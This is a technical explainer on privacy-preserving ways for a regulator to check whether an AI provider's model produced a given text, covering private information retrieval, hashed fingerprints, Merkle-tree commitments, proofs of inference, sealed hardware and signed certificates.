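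The comparison is weaker on privacy. The password services mostly hold data that criminals already have, which limits the harm if a user extracts some of it. An AI provider's logs contain conversations that nobody has leaked.

Password services can also choose their buckets more safely. Li and colleagues recommend choosing the bucket from a prefix of the hashed username alone, so that the bucket number reveals nothing about the password, and Google said it planned to switch to this method. The regulator usually doesn't know whose account produced the letter, so it has no equivalent of a username. It could give a date instead, but one day's codes take up 8 GB even at 8 bytes each.

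The biggest difference is that a thief must type a leaked password exactly, while a fraudster can change a few words of a letter and it will work just as well, but an exact lookup would miss the changed version.

### Matching edited texts

Pal and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem, because people often reuse a password with a small change, such as adding a 7 at the end. Their service, which the internet company Cloudflare uses, stores likely variants of each leaked password alongside the original. The user's software can also generate variants of the password it is checking. Each comparison is still exact, so the OPRF works as before. In their simulations, ten variants on each side reduced the success of attacks with altered passwords by 94% compared with exact checking. A prototype storing 1.14 billion username and password pairs returned a result in about half a second.

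This works for passwords because people alter them in a few predictable ways, but a 225-word letter has far too many variants for the same approach. Replacing a single word with any of 50,000 common words gives about 11 million versions, and replacing two gives more than 60 trillion.

Embeddings would stay similar despite such changes, but comparing them privately takes a lot of computation. Pal and colleagues considered comparing password embeddings using a general-purpose protocol that computes the similarity of two encrypted lists of numbers. They estimated that a single query of thousands of comparisons would take 16 seconds, excluding network delay. At that rate, comparing one letter with 3 × 10^10 responses would take years.

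Fuzzy private set intersection is a more specialised way to do this. Each party holds a set of points, each described by d numbers, and the asker learns which of its points lie within a chosen distance of one of the other party's. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) reports running times 9 to 145 times shorter than earlier protocols, and 3 to 13 times less communication, when distance is defined as the largest difference in any one number.

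Those tests used at most 65,536 points on each side and 16 numbers per point. The AI provider has about 460,000 times as many records, and a typical embedding has 768 numbers. The length of the embeddings may be the harder problem. *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026) explains that protocols which sort points into a grid have an overhead of 2^d, where d is the count of numbers per point. This overhead is about 65,000 for 16 numbers and more than 10^231 for 768. The paper treats high-dimensional protocols as a separate class and also mentions work on Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two codes differ. That work could suit fingerprints made of bits, if similar texts were designed to have fingerprints that differ in only a few positions. Even so, a fuzzy search of a large provider's logs would be far beyond the scale of the 2026 tests.

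Passage fingerprints make fuzzy matching unnecessary, because an edited letter still contains many passages that match exactly. The regulator uses the OPRF to get a separate code for each of its letter's 20 fingerprints. With 30 daily keys, this takes 600 multiplications and about 19 KB of data in each direction. If the provider's server were as fast as Apple's, it would finish in under a second.

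The regulator also needs to know whether the matching fingerprints come from the same record, but readable record numbers would show anyone holding the set which codes belong together. Thomas and colleagues describe encrypting the information attached to an entry with a key derived from the item, so that only someone who already knows the item can read it. The provider could derive this key from the OPRF output. The regulator could then read record numbers only for passages in its own letter. If eight of the 20 fingerprints had the same record number, that would be good evidence of copying.

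The regulator would learn more than a yes or no, though, because it would see which passages matched and how many records contained each one. The provider can reveal less by dropping fingerprints of very common phrases, much as Pal and colleagues propose leaving the 10,000 most popular passwords out of their service. It could also use a form of private set intersection that reveals only a fact about the overlap, such as whether any record shares at least five fingerprints with the letter, but that would require more computing. Neither measure stops a requester from submitting invented passages to see whether they match.

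Fingerprints also make hash prefixes much more revealing. Suppose the regulator sends a 20-bit prefix for each of its 20 fingerprints and downloads the matching buckets. The provider can look for records with fingerprints in those buckets. By chance, about 11 of its 3 × 10^10 records would have fingerprints in both of a given pair of buckets, and probably none would have them in all of a given three. If the letter came from the model, its record would stand out, and the provider would know which response the regulator was investigating. Have I Been Pwned warns of a similar problem when a website checks a password after every keystroke, since someone who sees the series of requests may be able to work out the password.

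To keep the letter hidden, the regulator could download the full set of fingerprint codes and encrypted record numbers, which is about 10 TB, with 320 GB added every day. Otherwise, the regulator needs a way to fetch individual entries without the provider learning which ones.

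## Searching the records without revealing the query, using private information retrieval

Private information retrieval (PIR) lets an asker fetch an entry from a provider's database without the provider learning which one. Cryptographers devised it in the 1990s, first for databases copied across several servers and then for a single server. With PIR, the regulator could fetch the few entries it needs from the fingerprint index instead of downloading all 10 TB.

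### A database of four records

Suppose the database holds four one-digit records, arranged in a matrix:

3 1
4 2

The regulator wants the record at the top right. It writes a selection vector, (0, 1), with a 1 for the column it wants and a 0 for the other. Multiplying each row by this vector gives 3×0 + 1×1 = 1 and 4×0 + 2×1 = 2, the two entries in the second column. If the regulator encrypts the vector with a suitable scheme, the provider can do this multiplication without seeing where the 1 is.

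Henzinger, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *One Server for the Price of Two*, describe SimplePIR, the starting point for most of the recent work. Here is its method with small numbers, keeping only the last three digits of every result:

1. Both sides know two public numbers, 412 and 530. The regulator picks a secret number, 37, and two small random errors, 1 and −1.
2. It encrypts the 0 as 412×37 + 1 = 15,245, which becomes 245. It encrypts the 1 as 530×37 − 1 + 100 = 19,709, which becomes 709. The added 100 represents the 1.
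3. The provider multiplies its rows by (245, 709). The top row gives 3×245 + 1×709 = 1,444, or 444, and the bottom row gives 398.
4. The provider also multiplies its rows by the public numbers, which gives 766 and 708. These two results are called the hint.
5. The regulator computes 37×766 = 28,342, or 342, and subtracts it from 444. The result is 102. Rounding to the nearest hundred removes the error and leaves 100, so the record is 1.

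Without the secret, the provider can't tell whether 245 or 709 contains the 1. In this example it could try all 1,000 possible secrets, but SimplePIR uses 1,024 secret numbers of 32 bits each. Its security depends on the difficulty of recovering such secrets from results that contain small random errors. This is called the learning-with-errors problem, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve it.

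The hint doesn't depend on the query, so the provider can compute it in advance and give every asker the same one. The provider can therefore do 99.9% of its work before the query arrives.

### Why one server reads everything, and what a second one saves

The provider has to include every record in the multiplication, because it could skip the first column, for example, only if it knew that the regulator wanted nothing there. A single server's speed therefore depends on how fast it can read its whole database from memory. Henzinger and colleagues measured SimplePIR at 10 GB per second per core, or 81% of their machine's memory speed. The fastest earlier single-server scheme reached 0.26 GB per second on short records.

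Some PIR schemes avoid scanning the whole database for each query by doing separate preparation for each asker. *InsPIRe* (Mahdavi, Patel and colleagues, 2025) notes that one of them, Piano, first streams the entire database to the asker. A regulator that could receive the entire index would have little need for PIR.

The regulator doesn't need encryption if two servers hold the same database and don't share the requests they receive. To get the top-right record again, it picks a random set of records, say the 3 and the 2, and asks the first server for their sum, which is 5. It then asks the second server for the sum of the same set plus the wanted record, which is 6. The difference, 1, is the wanted record. If the random set already contains that record, the regulator leaves it out of the second request instead. Each server receives only a random set, so neither can tell which record the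 regulator wanted.

The two-server schemes that Henzinger and colleagues tested ran at 5.4 to 6.1 GB per second per core, or 11.8 GB per second for a version whose timing might reveal the query. Using two servers is therefore no longer much faster than SimplePIR, but it requires no hint and can greatly reduce the traffic. Two servers can also answer a query without scanning the whole database. Henzinger and Ragavan (2025), in *Two-Server Private Information Retrieval in Sublinear Time and Quasilinear Space*, turned an 11 GB database into a 1 TB data structure, from which the servers fetch and return only 4.4 MB per query. At the same ratio, the provider's 0.96 TB index of whole-response hashes would grow to about 87 TB.

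The organisation running the second server would hold a complete copy of the index, so it can't be the regulator, which isn't supposed to have one. If this organisation and the provider shared the requests they received, they could work out the query. An independent escrow company might be acceptable to both sides, but a single-server scheme avoids the need for a second operator.

### Looking up a code instead of a position

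In the toy example, the regulator knew which column it wanted. In practice, it knows the code of its letter but not where, or whether, the provider stored it. Keyword PIR solves this problem by letting the regulator search by code instead of by position. An early version searched a sorted tree one level at a time, which would take about 35 rounds of PIR for 3 × 10^10 records.

*Practical Keyword Private Information Retrieval from Key-to-Index Mappings* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tree with a direct calculation of each entry's position. In one design, a public hash function assigns each entry to a row of the matrix, and the asker fetches the whole row. Some rows have empty space, which makes the database up to 87% larger. Another design sorts the entries and gives the asker a small map, 324 KB for about a million entries, that predicts each entry's position to within four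 places. The asker then fetches the stretch of entries around the predicted position. The paper reports a lookup time of 47 milliseconds for a million 32-byte entries.

*LetoPIR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 51 to 185 times less communication with similar or less computation, and the person searching needs no hint.

For a yes-or-no lookup, the provider can keep the buckets of the hash-prefix method and let the regulator fetch one through PIR without revealing the prefix. *High-Throughput Private Information Retrieval with on-CPU Accelerators* (Kim, 2026) tested this on the 2.07 billion password hashes from Have I Been Pwned, arranged in 131,072 buckets of 88 KB.

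### Protecting the other records from the asker

Basic PIR hides the query from the provider but doesn't prevent the asker from seeing other records. In the toy example, the regulator wanted one record and received the whole column, including the 2 below it.

The regulator can also work out the other column. Its result for the top row was 102 before rounding, so the errors added up to 2. It chose those errors itself, 1 for the first column and −1 for the second, and it now knows that the second record is 1. The first record must therefore be 3, since 3×1 − 1×1 = 2. The same calculation on the bottom row gives 4, so a single query has revealed the entire database. The hint also reveals the top row, because only one pair of digits, 3 and 1, could have produced the value 766.

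A real matrix is much larger, so one query reveals a much smaller share of it. But if the provider arranged its 0.96 TB of hashes as a square matrix, each column would hold about 30,600 of them, slightly more than the bucket in the hash-prefix method. Unless the hashes were keyed, they would be just as open to guessing as those in the bucket. PIR researchers often accept this leakage because they have public databases in mind, such as web pages or leaked passwords. Kim states that his system "does not protect the database from the clients".

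Symmetric PIR also protects the database, so the asker learns only the entry it requested. TU Berlin's *Symmetric PIR (SPIR)* traces the idea to a 1998 paper by Gertner, Ishai, Kushilevitz and Malkin. A lookup service for AI outputs needs this protection because its database consists of private conversations.

The provider can hide the other records by adding a large random error to each answer, which masks the revealing leftover, such as the 2 in 102. The error must be large enough to do this without spoiling the record the asker wants. Davidson, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlined Symmetric Private Information Retrieval via Rényi Divergence*, found a tighter way to calculate how much error is enough. Their system took 302 milliseconds of server computation and 8 MB of communication to search a million records of 1 KB. If the time grew in proportion, a search of 0.96 TB would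 take nearly five minutes. Davidson and colleagues also warn that schemes in which the asker downloads a hint need extra protection for the database.

In *Practical Keyword SPIR with Lightweight Clients*, Li, Liu and Yi (2026) built a symmetric form of keyword PIR after finding that the more efficient designs by Hao and colleagues reveal too much. They tested their design on up to 4.2 million entries, but the regulator's provider has about 7,000 times as many responses.

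The keyed codes from the previous method are a simpler solution at this scale. The regulator uses the oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) to obtain the code for its own text, then fetches the matching bucket through ordinary PIR. It still receives thousands of other entries, but they look random without the provider's key, as does anything it could extract from the errors or the hint. With the record numbers encrypted as described earlier, the regulator can't tell which entries belong together. Neither this method nor symmetric PIR stops the regulator from submitting invented passages.

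This combination has a long-term weakness because the usual OPRF relies on elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could calculate the provider's secret key from its public one, and anyone who had saved the codes could then test guesses against them. Davidson, Nogueira and colleagues designed their scheme to resist quantum computers.

### What a search costs

Kim compared his own system, AltoPIR, with several others on the same machine, using a 1 GB database of 32 KB records. The times are for a single query on one core. The last column shows how many queries a 16-core processor can answer each second when it handles them in batches.

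| System | Upload | Download | Hint the asker stores | Time per query | Queries per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePIR | 64 KB | 211 KB | 211 MB | 77 ms | Not given |
| YPIR+SP | 686 KB | 120 KB | None | 384 ms | Not given |
| InsPIRe | 392 KB | 96 KB | None | 315 ms | 28 |
| ReinsPIRe | 270 KB | 94 KB | None | 155 ms | 83 |
| AltoPIR | 192 KB | 112 KB | None | 123 ms | 2,013 |

SimplePIR is still the fastest for a single query on one core. Its successors mostly remove the hint, which is data a client must download before its first query. Removing it suits a newsroom that asks one question a year. AltoPIR's advantage comes from batching, which lets it read each part of the database once for many queries. It processes the batch with matrix circuits built into recent Intel processors.

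At SimplePIR's original rate of 10 GB per second per core, scanning the 0.96 TB index of whole-response hashes takes about 96 core-seconds, or one second on 96 cores. Scanning the 19 TB fingerprint index takes about 1,920 core-seconds. The letter has 20 fingerprints, so searching for each one separately would take 38,400 core-seconds, or nearly 11 hours on one core.

Batching queries lowers these figures considerably. With batching, AltoPIR answered 492 queries a second on an 8 GB database, or about 246 GB per second per core. At that rate, the whole-response search takes about 4 core-seconds and each fingerprint search about 78, so all 20 fingerprint searches would take about 26 minutes on one core. The rate assumes large batches, so the provider would need to combine the regulator's 20 fingerprint queries with others to reach it.

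Graphics processors are even faster, and an AI company has plenty of them. In *From Lattices to Tensor Cores*, Sabhnani and Wu (2026) used eight to answer 128 queries on a 256 GB database in 119 milliseconds. At the same 32 GB per processor, the whole-response index would need 30 processors and the fingerprint index 600. For an 8 GB copy of Wikipedia, they put the computing cost at $0.20 per million queries. The whole-response index is 120 times larger, so a million queries might cost about $24 if enough arrived together.

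The provider also pays to keep the index in memory between queries. The cloud machines that the Tiptoe search engine's developers rented in 2023 had 32 GB of memory each and cost $0.252 an hour. Even if the provider reduced the fingerprint index to 10 TB, it would need at least 300 of these machines, at about $76 an hour. A provider that expected few queries could load the index once a day and answer that day's queries together.

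### A log that changes every day

The provider in the example adds a billion responses a day and deletes a billion old ones, which is a problem for systems with hints. *ZipPIR* (2026) notes that a provider using SimplePIR has to recalculate the hint and send it out again whenever the database changes. A SimplePIR hint for N bytes of data is roughly 4√N KB, so every asker would have to download 3.9 GB each day for the whole-response index.

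The provider can avoid most of this by keeping a separate database for each day. Each day, it prepares only the newest database and deletes the oldest along with its key. A day's whole-response hashes take 32 GB, with a hint of about 0.7 GB. The regulator searches all 30 databases so that the provider doesn't learn which date the regulator is interested in. The total data to scan stays the same, but the regulator has to send 30 queries instead of one.

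AltoPIR took 89 seconds to prepare 8 GB of data on one processor. At that rate, preparing a day of whole-response hashes would take about six minutes, and preparing a day of shortened fingerprint entries (320 GB) would take about an hour. When a user deletes a conversation early, the provider has to change individual records. AltoPIR took 2.6 seconds to update one record and 3.6 seconds to update 64, so the provider should apply deletions in groups.

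### PIR and private set membership on the same letter

With private set membership, as described earlier, the regulator must either download every code or reveal hash prefixes. PIR avoids both but requires more computation. The table compares all three methods for the 20-fingerprint letter, using daily keys and the 10 TB index. The PIR figures assume SimplePIR at 10 GB per second per core.

| Method | What the provider learns about the letter | What the regulator downloads | Provider's work per letter |
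|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed codes, chosen by hash prefix | Probably which response matches | About 180 MB per letter | 600 multiplications |
| Full copy of keyed codes | Nothing | 10 TB, then 320 GB a day | 600 multiplications |
| Keyed codes, fetched by PIR | Nothing | 68 GB of hints, then 2.3 GB a day, plus 1.4 GB per letter | 600 multiplications and 19,200 core-seconds |

With PIR, the regulator would also upload about 1.4 GB per letter. A system without hints would remove the largest download, but nobody appears to have tested one on terabytes of data.

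A regulator that checks letters every day might prefer the full copy, because its queries would then put almost no load on the provider. The case for PIR is even weaker for an exact search of whole responses, where the copy is only 240 GB. PIR makes more sense for fingerprints, and for schools and newsrooms that can't store terabytes or that the provider wouldn't trust with a permanent copy. In all three methods, the regulator still has to trust that the provider put the right records in the database.

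### Searching by similarity

Fingerprints fail if the fraudster has rewritten nearly every phrase, but embeddings could still find the letter. *Private Web Search with Tiptoe*, by Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues, describes a search engine that uses embeddings to search 360 million web pages privately.

Tiptoe groups pages with similar embeddings into clusters and publishes the average embedding, or centroid, of each. On its own computer, the asker computes the embedding of its text and finds the nearest centroid. It then builds a vector with a block for each cluster, puts its embedding in the block for the chosen cluster and zeros everywhere else, and encrypts the vector. The servers multiply their matrix of embeddings by this vector and return an encrypted similarity score for every page in the chosen cluster. As with ordinary PIR, the servers don't learn which cluster the asker chose.

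In an ordinary search engine, clusters save computation because the server examines only the few nearest the query. Tiptoe's servers must still process every page, since skipping a cluster would show that the asker hadn't chosen it. Clustering does reduce communication by a factor of 20, because the asker downloads scores for only one cluster. Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search*, measured how much hiding the cluster slows a search. On 100,000 passages, Tiptoe took about 190 times as long as an unprotected search. EMVP, which encrypts the query but reveals the cluster, took about four times as long. In the regulator's case, though, the provider could learn from the cluster roughly what the letter was about.

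A Tiptoe search of 360 million pages took 2.7 seconds and used 145 core-seconds, 56.9 MiB of communication and $0.003 of computing. Most of the communication happened before the user typed a query. With two servers that don't collude, communication would fall to about 1 MiB. The developers estimated that searching 8 billion documents would require 1,900 core-seconds and 140 MiB. Extending their estimate to 30 billion responses gives about 7,100 core-seconds and 270 MiB, which a large provider could afford.

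The loss of accuracy is more serious. In tests with real web queries, Tiptoe searched the cluster containing the best answer only about 35% of the time, and it could not find that answer when it searched the wrong cluster. Searches for a paraphrased letter should succeed more often, because the letter's embedding is probably much closer to that of the original than a short question's is to that of the page that answers it. But nobody seems to have measured this for stored AI outputs, and a provider would need to measure it before telling a court that a search had found nothing. Tiptoe is also weak on exact strings such as phone numbers and addresses, which may be the most distinctive parts of a fraudulent letter.

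Tiptoe also assumes that its documents are public. The asker receives a score for how similar its text is to each document in the cluster, which for the provider's logs could mean about 170,000 private responses. Each score is a sum of products, and Tiptoe shortens its embeddings to 192 numbers, so an asker could calculate every embedding in the cluster with 192 suitably chosen queries. Kermarrec and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover substantial parts of a text from its embedding. As explained earlier, keyed codes can't protect embeddings.

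Some newer systems do limit what the asker learns, including Panther, which uses a single server. *Hybrid privacy-aware semantic search* (2026) reports that Panther takes 18 seconds and uses 284 MB to search 10 million items. The provider has 3,000 times as many responses, so if the time grew in proportion, checking one letter would take about 15 hours. Accuracy is harder to compare because private search systems don't share a single measure of quality, as *Holo-NN* (2026) finds in listing results for Panther, Tiptoe and five others.

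## Proving that the provider's answer is true

A provider that can't see which letter the regulator is searching for can't give a false answer about that letter in particular, but it can tamper with the records beforehand. For example, if a newspaper prints the fraudster's letter on Tuesday, the provider could find it in the logs and delete it that evening. A private search by the regulator on Wednesday would then find nothing, even though every step of the protocol worked correctly.

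To show that its answers are true, the provider can end each day by publishing a commitment, a short value that ties it to that day's log without revealing the log. It can then prove to the regulator that a record is in that log, or that the log contains no matching record.

### Committing to a day's log

The usual commitment for a long list is a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes with a single hash, the root, at the top. For a log of four entries, A, B, C and D, the provider takes these steps:

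1. It hashes each entry, which gives a, b, c and d.
2. It hashes them in pairs: e = Hash(a, b) and f = Hash(c, d).
3. It hashes those two results to get the root, Hash(e, f), and publishes it.

To prove that C is in the log, the provider sends the regulator C, d and e. The regulator hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get f, and combines e with f. If the result equals the published root, C was in the log when the provider published the root. Changing any entry would change the root, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry that produces the same root.

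Each additional level doubles the number of entries a tree can hold, so the proofs stay short. A tree of 3 × 10^10 records has 35 levels, so proving that it contains a particular record takes 35 hashes, or 1,120 bytes. If the provider builds a separate tree for each day's billion records, each proof takes 30 hashes.

The entries should be the keyed codes from the index rather than the responses themselves. Otherwise, the regulator could test guesses about D against the hash d that it received with the proof for C.

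### Proving that no record matches

Proving that a code is absent requires more structure, such as sorting the codes before building the tree. If the letter's code is 500, the provider shows that codes 480 and 530 occupy neighbouring positions, which leaves no room for 500. This takes two proofs, at most 70 hashes in total.

A dishonest provider could still put the codes in the wrong order. For example, it could hide 500 between 900 and 910, then truthfully show that 480 and 530 are neighbours. A sparse Merkle tree prevents this by using each code to determine its position. At each level, a 0 in the code leads left and a 1 leads right, so every code has exactly one possible place, and the provider proves that a code is absent by showing that its place is empty. With 256-bit codes the tree has 256 levels, but below the first 35 or so, almost every branch is empty. Anyone can compute the hash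 of an empty branch, so the provider again needs to send only about 35 hashes.

In both cases, the provider has to know which code the regulator is asking about, and it could use the code to find the response. To keep the query private, the provider can build the tree from the hash-prefix buckets described earlier. It hashes each of the 2^20 buckets as a single entry and stores that bucket's 20-hash proof beside it. The regulator fetches the bucket and proof together through PIR, checks them against the root, and looks for its code. If the code isn't in the bucket, it isn't in the log, because it could not be in any other bucket. The proofs add 640 bytes to each bucket, or 0.67 GB in total. A regulator that holds a full copy of the codes doesn't need separate proofs, since it can rebuild the tree and compare the roots.

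Deletion complicates this. When a user deletes a conversation early, the provider has to remove the codes and publish a new root, and a provider with something to hide could falsely claim that a user had requested a deletion. If the provider also publishes the number of deletions, the regulator will know that the log has changed, but not who requested the change.

### Records that never reached the log

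A provider that leaves the letter out of the log before publishing the root can later prove truthfully that the log doesn't contain it, and no check of the tree can reveal the omission. The omission may be innocent. Some customers' contracts forbid logging, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives companies access to models, has invocation logging off by default.

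Receipts would let users detect some omissions. With each response, the provider sends a receipt, which is a signed promise to include the response's code in that day's tree. The user's software checks for the code the next day. If it is missing, the receipt and the root together prove to anyone that the provider broke its promise. Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that identify websites, uses the same kind of signed promise.

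The fraudster, however, has no reason to complain that his letter is missing. Many other users would never check unless their software did it for them, and in a chatbot app, the provider writes that software. Receipts therefore work best for people who want a record, such as a business that may have to show what output a model gave it.

An auditor can test the log without relying on users. It opens ordinary accounts, sends prompts, saves the replies and looks them up after the provider has published the root. If the provider omits a share f of responses at random, the chance that n tests reveal at least one omission is

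1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of responses are missing from the log, 300 tests have a 95% chance of finding a gap. If the provider omits only one kind of text, the auditor has to request that kind. For example, if the provider drops a tenth of all letters demanding money, 30 test letters have a 96% chance of exposing the omission, as long as the provider can't tell the auditor's accounts from other users'. But if the provider drops only the fraudster's letter, testing can't reveal it, because all the auditor's own replies are in the log.

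In the newspaper example, independent timestamps stop the provider from rebuilding last week's log after the letter becomes news. An outside service signs each root and the time it arrived, then publishes the list so that the provider can't show different roots to different people. To falsify the log, the provider would have had to decide that day which of a billion responses might later embarrass it.

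Few texts cause trouble that quickly, so timestamps are probably the most useful of these remedies for the effort they require. They are weaker when the provider's safety monitoring flags a conversation within minutes, because the provider then knows about the problem before it has to publish that day's root. Publishing a root every hour would shorten that window, but 30 days would then require 720 trees instead of 30.

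A more demanding approach is to record responses without relying on the provider. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that taps the network connections of AI servers, backs up the taps with repeated computation and physical monitoring, and needs almost no equipment that both sides must trust. The design is meant for verifying how a company uses its computers, but an oversight body could adapt it by having a tap hash every outgoing response and comparing the hashes with the log. The tap would have to see the responses before encryption, so private conversations could leak from it.

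### Proving that the model generated the text

A Merkle proof shows that the provider recorded the letter, but not that its model generated it. A proof of inference can show this. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the statement to prove as

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the output, W the model's weights (the numbers that define it), x the prompt and r the seed for the random sampling. The provider publishes a commitment to W in advance. After running the model, it also commits to the intermediate results, and then answers random checks on them. A hash of everything it has committed to selects the checks, so it can't prepare false results that would pass.

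These checks are much cheaper than repeating the computation. A model spends most of its time multiplying matrices, and a simple version of the idea works on a small example:

(1 2 / 3 4) × (5 6 / 7 8) = (19 22 / 43 50)

To check this product, the regulator picks a random vector, say (1, 10). It multiplies the second matrix by the vector to get (65, 87), then the first matrix by that result to get (239, 543). Multiplying the claimed product by (1, 10) also gives (239, 543). If the provider had changed the 22 to 23, the first number would have been 249. Practical systems use a more elaborate check, called sumcheck, on committed values, so the verifier doesn't need the matrices. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights or any other hidden input.

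Most of this work is meant for customers, who know their own prompts and want to be sure they got the model they paid for. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) hides the provider's system prompt and the model's hidden reasoning, but anyone who checks the proof needs the user's request. A service for regulators would also have to hide the request.

If the prompt is completely hidden, a proof that it led to the letter doesn't show that the model composed the letter, because a model can be prompted to produce almost any text, for example with "Repeat the following letter". The provider should at least prove that the prompt and the response belong to the same record in a log it had already committed to. To rule out copying, it could also prove that the prompt shares no long passages with the letter.

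### Why the random draws must be fixed too

If the provider could choose the random draws afterwards, it could pick draws that produce each token of a letter its model would almost never write, and so "prove" that the model wrote it. It could also support a false denial by rerunning the real prompt with a new seed and presenting the different letter.

The provider therefore has to fix the seed before it knows the result, and someone else should contribute to the seed. Sable derives the seed from a random number that the client supplies. In a log lookup, the provider could commit to the seed in the same Merkle entry as the response. Song has the provider commit to its sampling rule and key along with the model, but doesn't guard against a provider that tries several random numbers of its own and keeps the output it likes best.

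Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which doesn't check sampling. According to Solberg, FlashProve's default proof shows that a single token was the model's most probable next choice. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard.

### What proofs of inference cost

Proofs of inference have recently become much faster. In 2024 the zkLLM system proved outputs from models of up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, and in 2025 zkGPT proved outputs from the much smaller GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. In November 2026 Anthropic and its academic partners proved outputs from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s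 FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

The table's zkLLM figures are from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), and its overhead for FlashProve is from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time | Compared with running the model | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
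| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens | 34 s | 341 times | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 41 to 50 times | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s each, in batches | 72 to 94 times | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | Random samples of one response | 450 s | Not given | Partly proved |

These times depend heavily on the hardware and on what the testers counted. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM on a model of the same size.

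Proving every response would be far too expensive. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so a billion such proofs a day would cost $64 million. FlashProve also takes 39 minutes to prepare a commitment to the weights, which covers about 16 million requests, as many as the example provider handles in 23 minutes. The provider could easily afford to prove only the disputed responses if it had kept the prompt and seed for each.

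However, a proof made weeks later might not work. Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only integers, because floating-point results can change with the hardware and the way the software groups requests. Sable's version picks the same most likely token as the original model at 86.3% of positions. One different token can change everything after it, so the provider would have to serve the integer version from the start. Song avoids the need for an integer version by recording intermediate results while the ordinary model runs and allowing for rounding errors.

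Song's proofs check only random samples of the computation and the generated tokens. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens and still pass. That may be enough to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but not to show that a model wrote a particular letter. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also saves work by proving only a sample of the model's layers. Its largest test, on a 70-billion-parameter model, was a single run.

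*Towards Verifiable AI* reduces the computation much further. The provider commits to all the intermediate results in a Merkle tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals a few that the verifier selects. Checking them takes 12 milliseconds. But the provider must also reveal the weights involved, which companies with secret models would resist. Sable leaks weights too, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model.

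Even a perfect proof of the model's computation leaves out some of what the provider's software does. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing systems don't cover the rest of the pipeline, which for an AI agent includes calls to outside tools. For the regulator, though, the main limitation is that a proof of inference can support only a yes. To prove a no, the provider would have to rule out every prompt and seed that could have led to the letter. A provider that wants to deny the letter can simply not produce a proof, so the committed log matters more. (Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a provider ran a watermark test correctly, and there a no is possible.)

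### Running the log on sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter it. When the program starts, the chip hashes the program's code and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The signed hash is called an attestation. If the hash matches that of a program experts have inspected, the regulator knows that the provider's machine is running that program.

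The provider could run the logging program this way and have it add each response to the log before sending it to the user. Since the chip runs the program normally, without proving each step, this takes far less computation than a proof of inference. Unlike a Merkle tree, it also catches omissions at the source, but only for responses that pass through the sealed program. An attestation from one machine can't rule out that another machine, with no logging, answered the fraudster.

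In June 2025 Anthropic and Pattern Labs outlined a system in which a server releases decryption keys only to machines that started up with the approved software. According to noze, they called it "just a sketch". It could keep unapproved machines from running the model by mistake, but it wouldn't stop a provider that kept another copy of the weights from running that copy on them.

Sealed hardware also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. According to Song, this includes trusting the manufacturer's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels (clues such as timing that reveal what sealed code is doing). Song adds that the approach doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. According to noze, Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection it promises for its H100 chip. This is a serious gap because the provider, or a cloud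 company it pays, has the machines in its own building. In 2025 academic researchers extracted attestation keys from sealed processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to the memory. A provider that did the same could sign false attestations.

### Certificates issued with the text

The option that takes the fewest resources is a certificate that the provider issues when the model generates the text. The provider hashes the response, adds the model's name and the time, and signs the result with a private key. The user can download the certificate and give it to anyone, who can then check it with the provider's public key. Nobody has to search a log or contact the provider, so a check doesn't expose the asker's text or other users' logs. A signature takes about 64 bytes. Changing even one comma in the text makes the certificate invalid.

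The EU considered making such certificates compulsory. In December 2025, *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) stated in sub-measure 1.2.1 that companies signing the Code "will implement" a signed manifest to certify where a text came from. By March 2026, *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) had moved the certificates to sub-measure 1.1.1 and only "encouraged" companies to offer them as a download.

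The final Code, from June 2026, appears not to require certificates. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, summarises the Code's measures without mentioning them, and Measure 1.2 now covers preserving existing marks. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that free-form text needs only one layer of marking, a watermark on texts of more than 200 tokens. Freshfields lists only the most notable changes, so the final Code may still encourage certificates.

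The final Code allows a provider to sign its answers. PLMJ, another law firm, reports that users can export a detection result with a digital signature, a hash, an identifier and a timestamp. A regulator could later use the signed result to prove what the provider had told it. The provider would then have trouble disowning a false denial, though the signature wouldn't prove that an answer was true.

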